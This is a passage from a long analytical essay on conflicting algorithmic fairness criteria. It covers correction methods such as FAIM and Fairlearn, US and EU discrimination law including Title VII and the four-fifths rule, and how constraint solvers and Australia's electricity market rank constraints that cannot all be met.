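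Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can equalize the chosen error with fewer mistakes than theirs, unless someone can improve the predictions for group A. They admit that most practitioners would object to coin tosses in medicine or criminal justice. The method failed on COMPAS because, even if every white defendant received the white base rate as a score, white people who did not reoffend would still have a lower average score than black people who did not.

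An alternative is to learn more about the people the tool predicts badly. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes a separate information budget for each group, and reports that this can equalize one error rate and keep calibration without this kind of randomization. But the second error rate remains unequal here too.

### Mix the criteria

A tool could partly meet several criteria instead of fully meeting one. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for this called FAIM (Fair Interpolation Method). It starts with an existing tool's scores and a record of what happened to the people it scored.

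1. FAIM makes a calibrated version of the scores. It replaces each score with the share of people in the group with that score who had the outcome.
2. It makes a second version, in which people without the outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group.
3. It makes a third version that does the same for people with the outcome.
4. It blends the three versions using weights that add up to 1, and produces a table for each group that converts old scores into new ones.

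Blending moves scores along the scale. If two versions of the scores have the same spread but are centred on 40 and 50, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a blend centred on 48. Giving one criterion a weight of 1 satisfies it in full, whereas a mixture generally satisfies none of them fully. Zehlike and colleagues cannot rule out that a mixture might make all three worse, though this did not happen in their experiments.

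Zehlike and colleagues first tried FAIM on 100,000 simulated loan applicants and a deliberately biased tool, which turned down 99 per cent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 0.2 per cent in the other. With equal weights on the three criteria, these figures became 45 and 3 per cent, a much smaller gap but still a very large one. On COMPAS, FAIM changed the classification of only a few people near the cutoff. Zehlike and colleagues thought the original predictions were so poor that they recommended abandoning COMPAS, because it was "futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing".

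They also claim that FAIM can help developers comply with legal duties that conflict. European Union law, for example, requires a bank's credit model to predict well, and also forbids practices that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Zehlike and colleagues argue that where the criteria behind these duties conflict, the law must accept a reasonable compromise, because it cannot demand the impossible. They suggest weights for several situations:

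| | Calibration | Balance among people without the outcome | Balance among people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans (outcome: default) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary hiring (outcome: being qualified) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosis of a deadly illness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The reasoning behind the order of the weights is sensible. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary test, so missed cases are the errors that matter most in medicine. But this reasoning doesn't justify setting a weight at 0.35 rather than 0.25, and Zehlike and colleagues themselves call the weighting "a deeply normative choice".

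The legal claim is plausible where a court or regulator is allowed to balance one duty against another. It fails if the law makes each criterion a hard constraint, because a tool that only partly meets each of the three criteria then violates all of them. FAIM also gives people with the same original score different final scores depending on their group, which raises a separate legal question.

### How corrections perform on real data

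In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one common correction on eight tasks, including criminal justice, farm loans, healthcare and education. The correction, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cutoffs. Narla applied it to two or three types of model per task, 21 combinations in all, once to equalize selection rates and once to equalize error rates. The results for selection rates depended heavily on how unequal those rates were initially.

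| Gap in selection rates before correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Under 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures in the top row reflect measurement problems more than flaws in the correction. Four came from tasks with tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. It also succeeded in the remaining case when Narla chose the cutoffs using records the model had not been trained on. The sample is smaller than it looks, though, because five of the 14 cases use the same law-school data.

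A correction can also narrow the gap between groups while making decisions worse, and a regulator who looked only at the gap would miss this. On data from the loan company Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. A fairness correction brought this ratio to 0.97, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level. The original model had predicted it for under 4 per cent, and 20 per cent actually defaulted. The correction is also designed for a different kind of accuracy from the original model, so the fairness rule may explain only part of the increase.

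Narla imposed one criterion at a time, so the study does not test whether a tool can meet several at once. The results suggest that even a generous tolerance for a single criterion can be hard to meet. By the study's main measurements, nine of the 21 corrected models still had selection rates that differed by more than 10 points.

### Deny that fairness requires all the criteria

The philosopher Hedden argued in 2021 that calibration is the only one of these measures that bears on fairness, and that unequal error rates are morally irrelevant. As Raghavan summarizes the argument, a tool can make the best possible predictions from the available information, ignore group membership, and still have unequal error rates, even if the groups have equal base rates. Hedden holds that such a tool is not unfair, so fairness cannot require equal error rates.

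An invented case shows how this is possible. Half the people in each of two groups will reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 50 per cent. In group A, the evidence is informative, so half the people score 90 per cent and the other half 10 per cent. In group B, the evidence is poor, so half score 60 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. The scores are calibrated, and the court treats everyone with the same score alike. But among people who would not have reoffended, it detains 10 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

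If Hedden is right, the conflict disappears, because only one of the criteria was ever a requirement of fairness. The legal scholars and computer scientists in Raghavan's survey who defend error rates give several reasons to doubt this:

- The computer scientist Srebro says that a group with higher error rates is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. People in group B did nothing to make the evidence about them worse.
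- Hardt and colleagues argue that a rule against unequal error rates gives the tool's owner a reason to collect better data. In the example, the court would have to learn more about group B. It could also comply by making worse predictions about group A, which is the weakness of this argument.
- The legal scholar Hellman argues that calibration tells us what to believe, whereas fairness is about what we do. Hellman would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects how a decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake.

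Hellman's ratio is 1 for both groups in the invented case, so it indicates no unfairness there and to that extent supports Hedden. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 black defendants for every black reoffender it missed, but only about 0.76 white defendants for every white reoffender it missed, so the measure still casts doubt on COMPAS. The ratio can be equal across groups when PPV and the false negative rate are too, because the base rate cancels out. But equalizing it conflicts with equalizing both error rates.

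Calibration is not enough on any view of fairness that requires judging people as individuals. A tool that gave every member of a group the group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it would score people only by their group. The tool in Hedden's example avoids this problem because it ignores group membership and uses all the evidence.

The disagreement is about who should bear the harm when decisions based on limited evidence turn out to be wrong. If fairness only requires an honest use of the available evidence, Hedden's conclusion follows. If it also requires groups to share the harm from mistakes, error rates matter. Either way, the argument is about which rules a legislature should write. An agency already bound by two incompatible rules cannot ignore one of them just because a philosopher has shown that morality does not require it.

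### Change the decision or the conditions behind it

Green thinks the debate should start with why base rates differ. If they differ because of past and present injustice, adjusting a prediction leaves that injustice in place. Green's approach, "substantive algorithmic fairness", is to change what institutions do with predictions, or to change the social conditions that make base rates unequal.

Changing the decision can greatly reduce the effect of unequal error rates without changing the tool. Under the simple sentencing rule described earlier, cutting the range of sentences from 12 months to one would shrink the racial gap in Broward County from about two and a half months to about six days, even though the false positive rates would remain just as unequal.

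A court could also respond to a high score with help instead of punishment, such as treatment or housing. Raghavan notes that the theorems still apply but that the resulting inequalities may be less objectionable. The most serious error would then be failing to help someone who needed it. In Broward County, COMPAS missed white reoffenders far more often than black ones, so white defendants, rather than black defendants, would have the stronger claim of unfair treatment.

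Of these proposals, only changing social conditions addresses the cause of the conflict, which is unequal base rates. But this could take decades, and judges have to rule on bail in the meantime. Green accepts that deciding which reforms to make can be "a difficult and politically contested task". Raghavan adds that a private company may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to attempt them, whereas a government can at least settle the matter through democratic politics.

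### The choices that remain

Every one of these routes leaves somebody with a choice that the mathematics does not make.

| Route | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Accept small gaps | The size of the tolerance, and whether to measure it in points or as a ratio |
| Calibrate scores and equalize decisions | The cutoff, and so how many wrong flags are as bad as one missed case |
| Pass cases to a person | Which cases to pass on, and what rules bind the person |
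| Withhold predictions at random | Which error rate to equalize |
| Use FAIM | The weight on each criterion |
| Drop the criteria that fairness does not require | Which theory of fairness to follow |
| Change the decision or social conditions | What to change, who pays, and which rule applies in the meantime |

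## Does any law require the criteria that conflict?

The theorems create a legal problem only if some law requires the criteria that conflict. Computer scientists often borrow legal terms for their criteria, and Xiang and Raji (2019) argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that they often misread the law in doing so. American statutes define discrimination mainly by motive and causation, not simply by outcomes such as unequal error rates or selection rates, and they cover particular fields such as jobs and housing.

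In the COMPAS dispute, for example, the Constitution required neither side's criterion. A county's pretrial decisions are acts of government, so the guarantee of equal protection applies to them. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), that guarantee mainly concerns the decision maker's motives. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not invalid just because it affects a larger share of one race than of another. To win on this ground, a defendant in Broward County would have had to show that a discriminatory purpose caused the gap in false positive rates. ProPublica's figures might have helped as evidence, but the gap alone was not a violation.

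Employment law pays more attention to results, and it has the most detailed rules about them.

### Equal treatment and unequal results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This bar on disparate treatment resembles the idea that a tool should ignore group membership, but it concerns the employer's reasons more than the tool's inputs. Xiang and Raji think it highly contestable to equate using race as an input with disparate treatment, because an algorithm has no intentions of its own. An employer can also discriminate on purpose with a tool that doesn't use race as an input, for instance by choosing a requirement because few black applicants meet it.

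The rule about unequal results came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The company required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because it thought Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

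In 1989, the Court made such cases harder to win. It held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the burden of persuasion stayed with the worker. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a case today:

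1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An employer with unequal results is therefore liable only if it loses at the second or third step. Under another provision of Title VII, employers need not give any group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance. So the statute does not require equal selection rates, but employers must have a good reason for a practice that makes them unequal.

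*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives a typical example. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. In 2021, the agency won relief for women a trucking company had rejected solely because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test related to the job. A statistician would call these women false negatives, but the legal question was whether the test measured something the job required. Nobody had to show that its false negative rate was higher for women than for men.

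### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the legal rule that most resembles a statistical fairness criterion. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted jointly. The EEOC has since moved to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

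The rule is weaker than a requirement of equal selection rates because it allows a gap of up to a fifth. A larger gap is only evidence of adverse impact, and agencies may disregard it if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. However, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.

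Agencies also look first at the whole hiring process. If a written test favours one group and the interviews favour another, the overall selection rates may still pass, and the agencies then usually leave the separate stages alone.

An invented example shows why it makes sense to treat the rule only as evidence. An employer tests 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 can do the job, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 can. One test passes exactly those who can do the job. Another passes 70 per cent of those who can and 30 per cent of those who cannot, in both groups.

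| | Perfect test | Flawed test |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Group B applicants who pass | 30 | 42 |
| B's rate as a share of A's | 60% | 84% |
| People who pass but cannot do the job | 0 | 36 |
| People who fail but can do the job | 0 | 24 |

The perfect test fails the four-fifths rule and the flawed one passes. Failing the rule only triggers further inquiry, so the employer can keep the perfect test by showing that it predicts who can do the job. If the rule were a hard constraint, the employer would have to give up the perfect test.

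The flawed test also shows that a test with equal error rates can satisfy the four-fifths rule even when base rates differ. The theorem from the earlier section rules out equal selection rates for such a test, but selection rates of 50 and 42 per cent are close enough for the guideline. With the earlier example's base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the test would fail the rule, because group B's selection rate would be only 76 per cent of A's.

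### Rules about prediction

An employer has to justify a test that has an adverse impact, and under the EEOC guidelines it usually does so with a validity study. One kind checks whether scores are related to later performance at work, and the relationship generally has to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Two other kinds check whether the test is a fair sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist, or whether it measures a trait the job requires.

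A test can be valid for the workforce as a whole but work less well for some groups, so the guidelines have a separate provision on test fairness. A test may be unfair if one group usually gets lower scores but does not perform correspondingly worse on the job. Suppose that among people who score 70, 60 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B turn out to be good workers. The test understates group B's ability, and the employer should replace it, revise it or change how it uses the scores.

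This is close to calibration, because it concerns whether the same score predicts the same performance in each group. But the wording is loose: an employer that keeps an unfair test must make the chance of being selected compatible with the chance of doing the job successfully. That could mean that individuals with equal prospects of success should have an equal chance of selection, or that each group's selection rate should be proportional to the share of the group who would succeed, which is the measure Miconi calls harshness. The flawed test above fails on the second reading, because it selects as many people from group A as can do the job, but 1.4 times as many from group B as can do it.

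The duty to study fairness is also limited. It generally applies if a test has an adverse impact on a group that makes up a significant part of the local labour market, and if a study is technically feasible. Under the guidelines, which describe fairness as "a developing concept", such studies are expected mainly from test developers and employers with many people in the same job. If a study isn't feasible, the employer can usually keep using an otherwise valid test.

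The guidelines contain both a rule of thumb about selection rates and a standard for prediction, and these can conflict. When they do, prediction takes priority. An employer may use a valid test despite its adverse impact, but if two tests are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

The ranking is not absolute. A test with a low correlation with performance and a large adverse impact will receive "close review", even if a big sample makes the correlation statistically significant. An official has to judge how much validity is enough to justify a given impact, because the guidelines don't specify it.

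### Equal error rates

Neither Title VII nor the guidelines require equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The other major federal discrimination statutes that Xiang and Raji discuss, on housing, age and disability, likewise define discrimination primarily by motive and causation. A rejected applicant might still use unequal error rates as evidence that a test is not job-related.

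Such a rule also faces a practical obstacle in hiring. An employer can count the people it selected and later see how many of them did well, but it rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Without that information, it cannot tell how many good workers it turned away, so it cannot calculate either error rate. Bargh and colleagues make the general point that equal error rates are a usable standard only where the true outcomes are known.

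Regulators have sometimes preferred to judge a tool by its inputs instead of its results. In 2019, the US housing department proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they did not use protected traits or close substitutes for them. Xiang and Raji object that leaving these variables out does not show that an algorithm has no causal effect on a group. Such a rule would have avoided conflict with the fairness theorems only because it would have permitted any pattern of errors.

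The law can also treat identical patterns of errors differently depending on their causes, which a court cannot determine from a table of error rates. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) describes a paper by the legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe that distinguishes discriminatory rules written into the code, patterns a system learned from skewed data, and design choices that nobody tested for discrimination. Eboigbe classifies the first as disparate treatment and the second as disparate impact. The third may breach a duty to investigate, though the law on this is still underdeveloped.

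### When the rule on treatment and the rule on results pull apart

The more serious conflict in American law is between treating everyone alike and avoiding unequal results. Suppose the employer in the example uses the perfect test, which passes 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. If the employer worries about a lawsuit, it has several options.

- **Lower the pass mark for group B only.** If 40 people in B pass, the employer reaches exactly four-fifths. But an applicant from A can now fail with a score that would have been enough for someone from B. This is disparate treatment, and since 1991 a separate provision has banned adjusting test scores by race or sex.
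- **Lower the pass mark for everyone.** If 75 people in A and 60 in B pass, the ratio is again 80 per cent and everyone faces the same standard. However, 55 of the 135 people who pass cannot do the job.
- **Keep the test and defend it.** The test is plainly job-related. No equally accurate test could have less impact, because it would have to pass the same 80 people.

The third option complies with both rules, so the feasible set is not empty. An employer whose test has nothing to do with the job can also comply with both, by dropping the test for everyone and choosing another. If the test is imperfect but useful, and a practical exercise predicts performance just as well while passing 48 people in A and 40 in B, the employer can switch to the exercise for all applicants. The business necessity defence and the search for alternatives address these situations, and together they remove most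 of the conflict in theory.

They work less well when the employer does not know whether its defence will succeed. Suppose that a firm with only 20 people in the job wants to show that its test predicts performance. The correlation in its sample would have to be about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 per cent level on the usual two-sided test. A test with a true correlation of 0.3 could be quite useful and still not reach significance. Under the guidelines, an employer that cannot feasibly run a study should instead minimize adverse impact or find some other justification. A cautious firm might prefer to adjust its results quietly, which the rule on disparate treatment forbids.

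The Office of Legal Counsel argues that this pressure makes the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. It says almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on someone, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It adds that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that lowers the pass mark for everyone could still be liable for discrimination.

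Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified impact, protects workers of every race equally, and does not force employers to favour anyone. This is right about what the statute requires, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about pressure, since an employer may fear losing a case it ought to win. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example, the firefighters' promotion exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), supports both sides. The city discarded the results because it feared liability, which shows that the pressure was real. But the Supreme Court held that the city lacked a strong basis for that fear, so the law had not been shown to require what the city did.

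Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to prove business necessity, a term Title VII does not define. The guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study relating scores to performance. The Office of Legal Counsel would ask only whether a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that background checks and aptitude tests are job-related. Under a standard that easy to meet, disparate impact would rarely constrain an employer and the conflict would almost disappear. A very strict standard would make the two rules clash more often, and employers with good tests may still lose. The office's opinion cannot settle which reading is correct for everyone, because it does not amend Title VII or abolish claims by private parties or under state law (*DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, National Law Review,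 2026).

Technical remedies that treat groups differently, such as Fairlearn's separate cutoffs and FAIM's separate score conversions, may also violate the rule on disparate treatment. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts will probably regard such methods as affirmative action, which may violate equal protection. They suggest a narrower justification from cases about government contracts, where courts have accepted explicit racial remedies for an institution's own discrimination. An agency would then have to estimate how much of today's gap its own past conduct caused, and correct only that much. This amount need not match what any fairness criterion requires. For example, an agency responsible for a third of a gap in error rates could not use this argument to close the whole gap.

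Xiang and Raji were more optimistic in 2019. They noted that some scholars read *Ricci* narrowly because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, while people scored by an algorithm usually have not. But later rulings have made race-conscious corrections riskier. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), for example, the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face no extra burden when they sue for disparate treatment. An applicant from group A could therefore challenge a lower pass mark for group B on the same terms as anyone else.

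### European Union law

European Union law also distinguishes between treatment and results. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. As in the United States, justification can remove the conflict, because such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

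The directive sets no numerical threshold, and a "particular disadvantage" might mean a lower selection rate or a higher chance of wrongful rejection. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) examines equal selection rates and a variant that compares people who are alike in some relevant respect. It finds little experimental research on whether such measures comply with EU law. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes considerations for choosing a fairness definition for each application, which suggests that the law has not already chosen one.

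The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must examine the data used to build them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against those biases. Neither duty specifies a fairness metric, and the Act does not specify which duty takes priority if reducing a bias makes the system less accurate.

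The Act is more specific about a conflict between correcting bias and protecting personal data. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, but a provider can hardly check a tool for ethnic bias without it. The 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems, but did not propose whether accuracy or equal treatment should take priority.

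### How much of the conflict is mandated?

None of the American or European rules discussed here requires calibration, equal error rates and equal selection rates together as hard constraints. Some favour one criterion, but always with a tolerance, an exception or a defence. The impossibility theorems therefore do not show that these rules require anyone to do the impossible.

The conflict between equal treatment and equal results has a firmer basis in the statutes, since Title VII bans disparate treatment and also limits disparate impact. An employer can normally obey both rules. It is most at risk of breaking one when it cannot prove that a test is justified, or discovers the problem only after people have taken the test. Even then, the rules usually do not contradict each other, but the employer cannot be sure what a court will accept.

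Most of the remaining conflict arises because the law uses words such as "bias", "disadvantage" and "appropriate" without naming a measure. Someone has to translate these words into numerical criteria before a tool can run, and can choose criteria that are impossible to meet together. If an agency's contract demands exactly equal error rates and exactly equal predictive values, the contractor may face constraints that no statute imposed.

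Choosing a single measure avoids that problem but is legally risky, because a court or regulator may later prefer another. The flawed test in the hiring example has equal error rates and satisfies the four-fifths rule, but 70 per cent of the people it passes in group A can do the job, compared with 50 per cent in group B. Its developer could truthfully report that it met two standards of fairness and still face accurate expert testimony that it failed a third.

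## What does an optimizer do when the constraints cannot all hold?

An optimizer, also called a solver, returns no decision if every constraint is hard and no decision meets them all. *Handling Challenging Models*, from the solver maker Gurobi, shows that the user instead sees the message "Model is infeasible" and a solution count of 0. The welfare office, with its budget of 100, 12 eligible applicants and minimum payment of 10, would get the same message. It could not pay anyone until someone changed the model.

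### Finding the conflict

The solver can help diagnose the conflict by finding an irreducible set of conflicting constraints, such as the office's three rules. Gurobi warns that a model may have several such sets, and that its software does not necessarily return the smallest.

Suppose the office's engineer combines coverage and the minimum payment into 12 constraints, each requiring a payment of at least 10 to one named applicant. The budget is the 13th constraint. Any 11 of the payments cost at least 110, so their constraints form an irreducible set with the budget. There are 12 such sets, each leaving out a different applicant. An official who sees only one of them might think the missing applicant has nothing to do with the problem.

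To make the model solvable, the office has to drop either the budget limit or the payments to two applicants. Dropping only one payment from the reported set is not enough, because the other 11 still cost 110. There are 66 possible pairs of applicants, so counting the budget limit, there are 67 minimal removals that would each restore a solution. Software can list all 67 but has no basis for choosing among them.

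An optimizer could drop as few constraints as possible. It would then drop the budget, which is one constraint, because every other option removes two. But when the same requirements were written as three rules, the options tied. The result depends on how the engineer happened to write the rules, and that is a poor reason to overspend public money.

Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* advises users to separate the constraints they can act on from those that are fixed, and to use this distinction when interpreting the conflict or directing the search. This is sensible for a factory, where nobody can change the size of a machine at short notice. In the welfare office, an engineer who marks the budget as fixed cuts the list of possible removals from 67 to 66, and each of those 66 turns two people away. Treating the budget as fixed may be the right reading of the law,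 but it is a legal judgment that could easily be mistaken for a technical setting.

In the early 1980s, the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson studied a very similar problem when they asked what happens to a legal code after a repeal. Suppose a town gives every resident a parking permit and lets every permit holder park in the market square. Together, these rules let residents park in the square. If the council repeals that permission without naming either rule, it must also drop at least one of them, and logic does not determine which. *On the Concept of Legal Order* concludes that repealing a derived rule can leave several alternative legal systems.

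Alchourrón and Makinson proposed ranking the rules in the code and using the ranking to choose among the versions that could survive. The ranking has to come from outside the logic, and courts have conventions for supplying one. An incomplete ranking may leave ties. If the budget ranks above all 12 payments, and the payments rank equally, the office still has 66 pairs to choose from. Maranhão et al. (2022) survey the theory that grew out of this work and discuss criticisms and open problems in applying it to changes in law.

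### Penalty weights

Engineers often want an answer every time, so they let the solver break constraints but penalize plans that do. A penalty weight is the amount added to a plan's score for each unit by which the plan breaks a constraint, and the solver looks for the plan with the lowest total score.

The office has a gap of 20 to close. Each unit of overspending closes 1 of it, and so does each unit by which someone's payment falls short of 10. Each person the office turns away closes 10. For any plan that breaks the rules no more than it has to,

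overspend + 10 × people unserved + total shortfall = 20.

The table shows five such plans. In the first penalty column every weight is 1. In the second, the weight on an unserved person is 11.

| Plan | Overspend | People unserved | Total shortfall | Penalty, all weights 1 | Penalty, weight 11 per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn two people away | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Turn one away, underpay the rest | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
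| Pay everyone about 8.33 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay everyone 9 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay everyone 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With every weight at 1, the solver excludes two people, because one person's exclusion counts the same as one unit of money and saves ten units. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, although they look it.

Changing the unit of money can reverse the answer, even if the rules, the applicants and the weights stay the same. If the office keeps its accounts in units 20 times as large, the budget is 5, the minimum payment is 0.5 and the gap is 1. The penalty for overspending is now 1 and the penalty for turning two people away is still 2, so the solver returns a plan that serves everyone.

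In the original units, two people get nothing if the weight on a person is below 10, and the office serves everyone if it is above 10. At exactly 10, all five plans tie. A small change in a number that few people will look at can therefore determine whether two people receive any help.

Even with a weight of 11, the last three plans tie, and which one the office gets may depend on the order in which the solver searches. Another plan with the same penalty pays ten people 9.99 each and two people 0.05 each. Everyone is "served", total spending is 100, and the total shortfall is 20. An engineer who noticed this problem could discourage such plans by penalizing the square of each person's shortfall, which gives equal payments the lowest penalty for a given total.

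One way to compare breaches measured in different units is to turn each into a proportion. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) does something like this for a system that ranks cases for blocking and adds a penalty when a block counts against a fairness criterion. The designer measures these breaches by number, value or loss, divides each measure by a fixed amount such as its baseline total, and then applies weights. In the welfare office, overspending by 20 breaks the budget by 20 per cent, turning two people away breaks coverage by about 17 per cent, and a shortfall of 20 is about 17 per cent of the 120 due. With equal weights, overspending is now the worst option and the other two tie. But this result depends on what someone chooses to divide by. If the office divides the shortfall by the budget instead of the amount due, it comes to 20 per cent and no longer ties with turning people away.

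### Strict ranking

A strict ranking of the rules avoids the need for penalty weights. The solver first minimizes breaches of the top rule, then minimizes breaches of the second without increasing those of the first, and so on. Because the office can meet any two of its three rules, the lowest-ranked rule is the only one broken. If coverage is last, for example, two people get nothing.

A strict ranking of the constraints is easier to explain to the public than a set of weights, and it does not depend on units. But it ignores how large each violation is. If the budget ranks above coverage, the office must avoid overspending by even one unit of currency, whether that means one person loses their payments or 1,000 people do.

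Weights can produce the same result as a ranking if they are far enough apart, but how far apart they must be depends on the facts. A weight of 11 puts coverage above the other two rules while the minimum payment is 10. If the minimum rises to 50, turning one person away saves 50 units of money penalty, so a weight of 11 no longer stops the optimizer from turning people away, even though nobody decided to lower the priority of coverage.

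### How Australia's electricity market ranks its constraints

Electricity grid operators routinely use penalty weights, and Australia publishes its own. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the National Electricity Market, which covers the east and south of the country. Every five minutes, its software chooses how much each generator should produce, subject to limits on power lines, generators and reserves. AEMO's *Dispatch information* calls a solver's failure to return an answer "unacceptable".

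AEMC's *National Electricity Rules Chapter 3* (2020), from the commission that makes the market's rules, requires AEMO to have procedures for relaxing constraints when no solution meets them all. AEMO must consult the market's registered participants, aim for a "reasonable dispatch outcome", act consistently with its system security duties and report any relaxation. The clause leaves the numbers to AEMO.

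AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) supplies them. The cost of breaking a constraint is

penalty factor × market price cap × megawatts of breach.

With a hypothetical price cap of $20,000 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 30 would set the penalty at $600,000 for each megawatt of breach. Nobody pays this penalty, which only steers the solver. AEMO then loosens the broken constraints and recalculates prices to keep the penalties out of the market price. Nearly all the factors are above 1, because otherwise the software might break a constraint instead of using an available but expensive generator.

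The schedule of June 2024 lists 50 types of constraint. These are some of them:

| Constraint | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Keep equipment that is out of service at zero | 1,160 |
| Respect how fast a generator can change its output | 1,155 |
| Respect the capacity of links between regions | 1,150 |
| Follow AEMO's security directions to a generator | 755 |
| Stay within network limits that protect equipment after a fault | 360 |
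| Match supply to demand, without cutting off customers | 150 |
| Stay within network limits for stability | 35 |
| Stay within network limits for overheating | 30 |
| Hold enough of each kind of frequency reserve | 4 to 10 |
| Share output fairly between generators with equal bids | 0.000001 |

Some of these numbers determine who loses power. For the same number of megawatts, the software will exceed the limits for stability and overheating first, cut off customers second, and exceed the limits that protect equipment last.

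AEMO wants to rank the constraints, but a solver adds up their penalties, so several minor constraints can together outweigh a major one. Much of the schedule is designed to prevent this. For example, a security direction has to override two limits that a generator's owner may have entered, with factors of 380 and 370. These total 750, so AEMO set the direction's factor at 755. A rule about how certain fast-starting generators warm up has to outweigh that direction and the limit at 370 combined, which total 1,125, so its factor is 1,130.

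The factor of 150 for supplying customers has a similar origin. The factors for the five reserve services that guard against a drop in frequency add up to 37. AEMO wanted the software to give up all five services at four generating units, a total of 148, before cutting off any customers. By the same arithmetic, a fifth unit would bring the total to 185 and could reverse the order, so the ranking isn't guaranteed for combinations AEMO didn't plan for.

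The number for sharing output between equal bids is tiny, but it breaks ties that the solver would otherwise break arbitrarily. AEMO applies it only to energy. According to the schedule, when companies offer frequency reserves at the same price, the software chooses among them "randomly", depending on how it reached the solution.

### Who sets the factors and how they change

AEMO's operations staff prepared the 2024 schedule, and a group manager approved it three days before it took effect. An earlier review of the schedule, in 2022 and 2023, involved the public more. AEMO planned two rounds of submissions, of about a month each, and a final report seven months after the first paper. The rules guarantee consultation only for registered participants, such as generators and network companies, so AEMO does not have to consult households, even though they can lose electricity under the ranking.

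AEMO can change the factors at short notice. McArdle (2025), in *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors*, reproduces a notice that AEMO sent on 16 September 2025 for changes taking effect on 19 September. The changes added a constraint on minimum system load, which concerns periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3. AEMO may also change factors during live operation if the software produces unreasonable results. According to AEMO's *Policy and process documentation*, the latest schedule dates from 2 December 2025, so some of the 2024 values may no longer apply.

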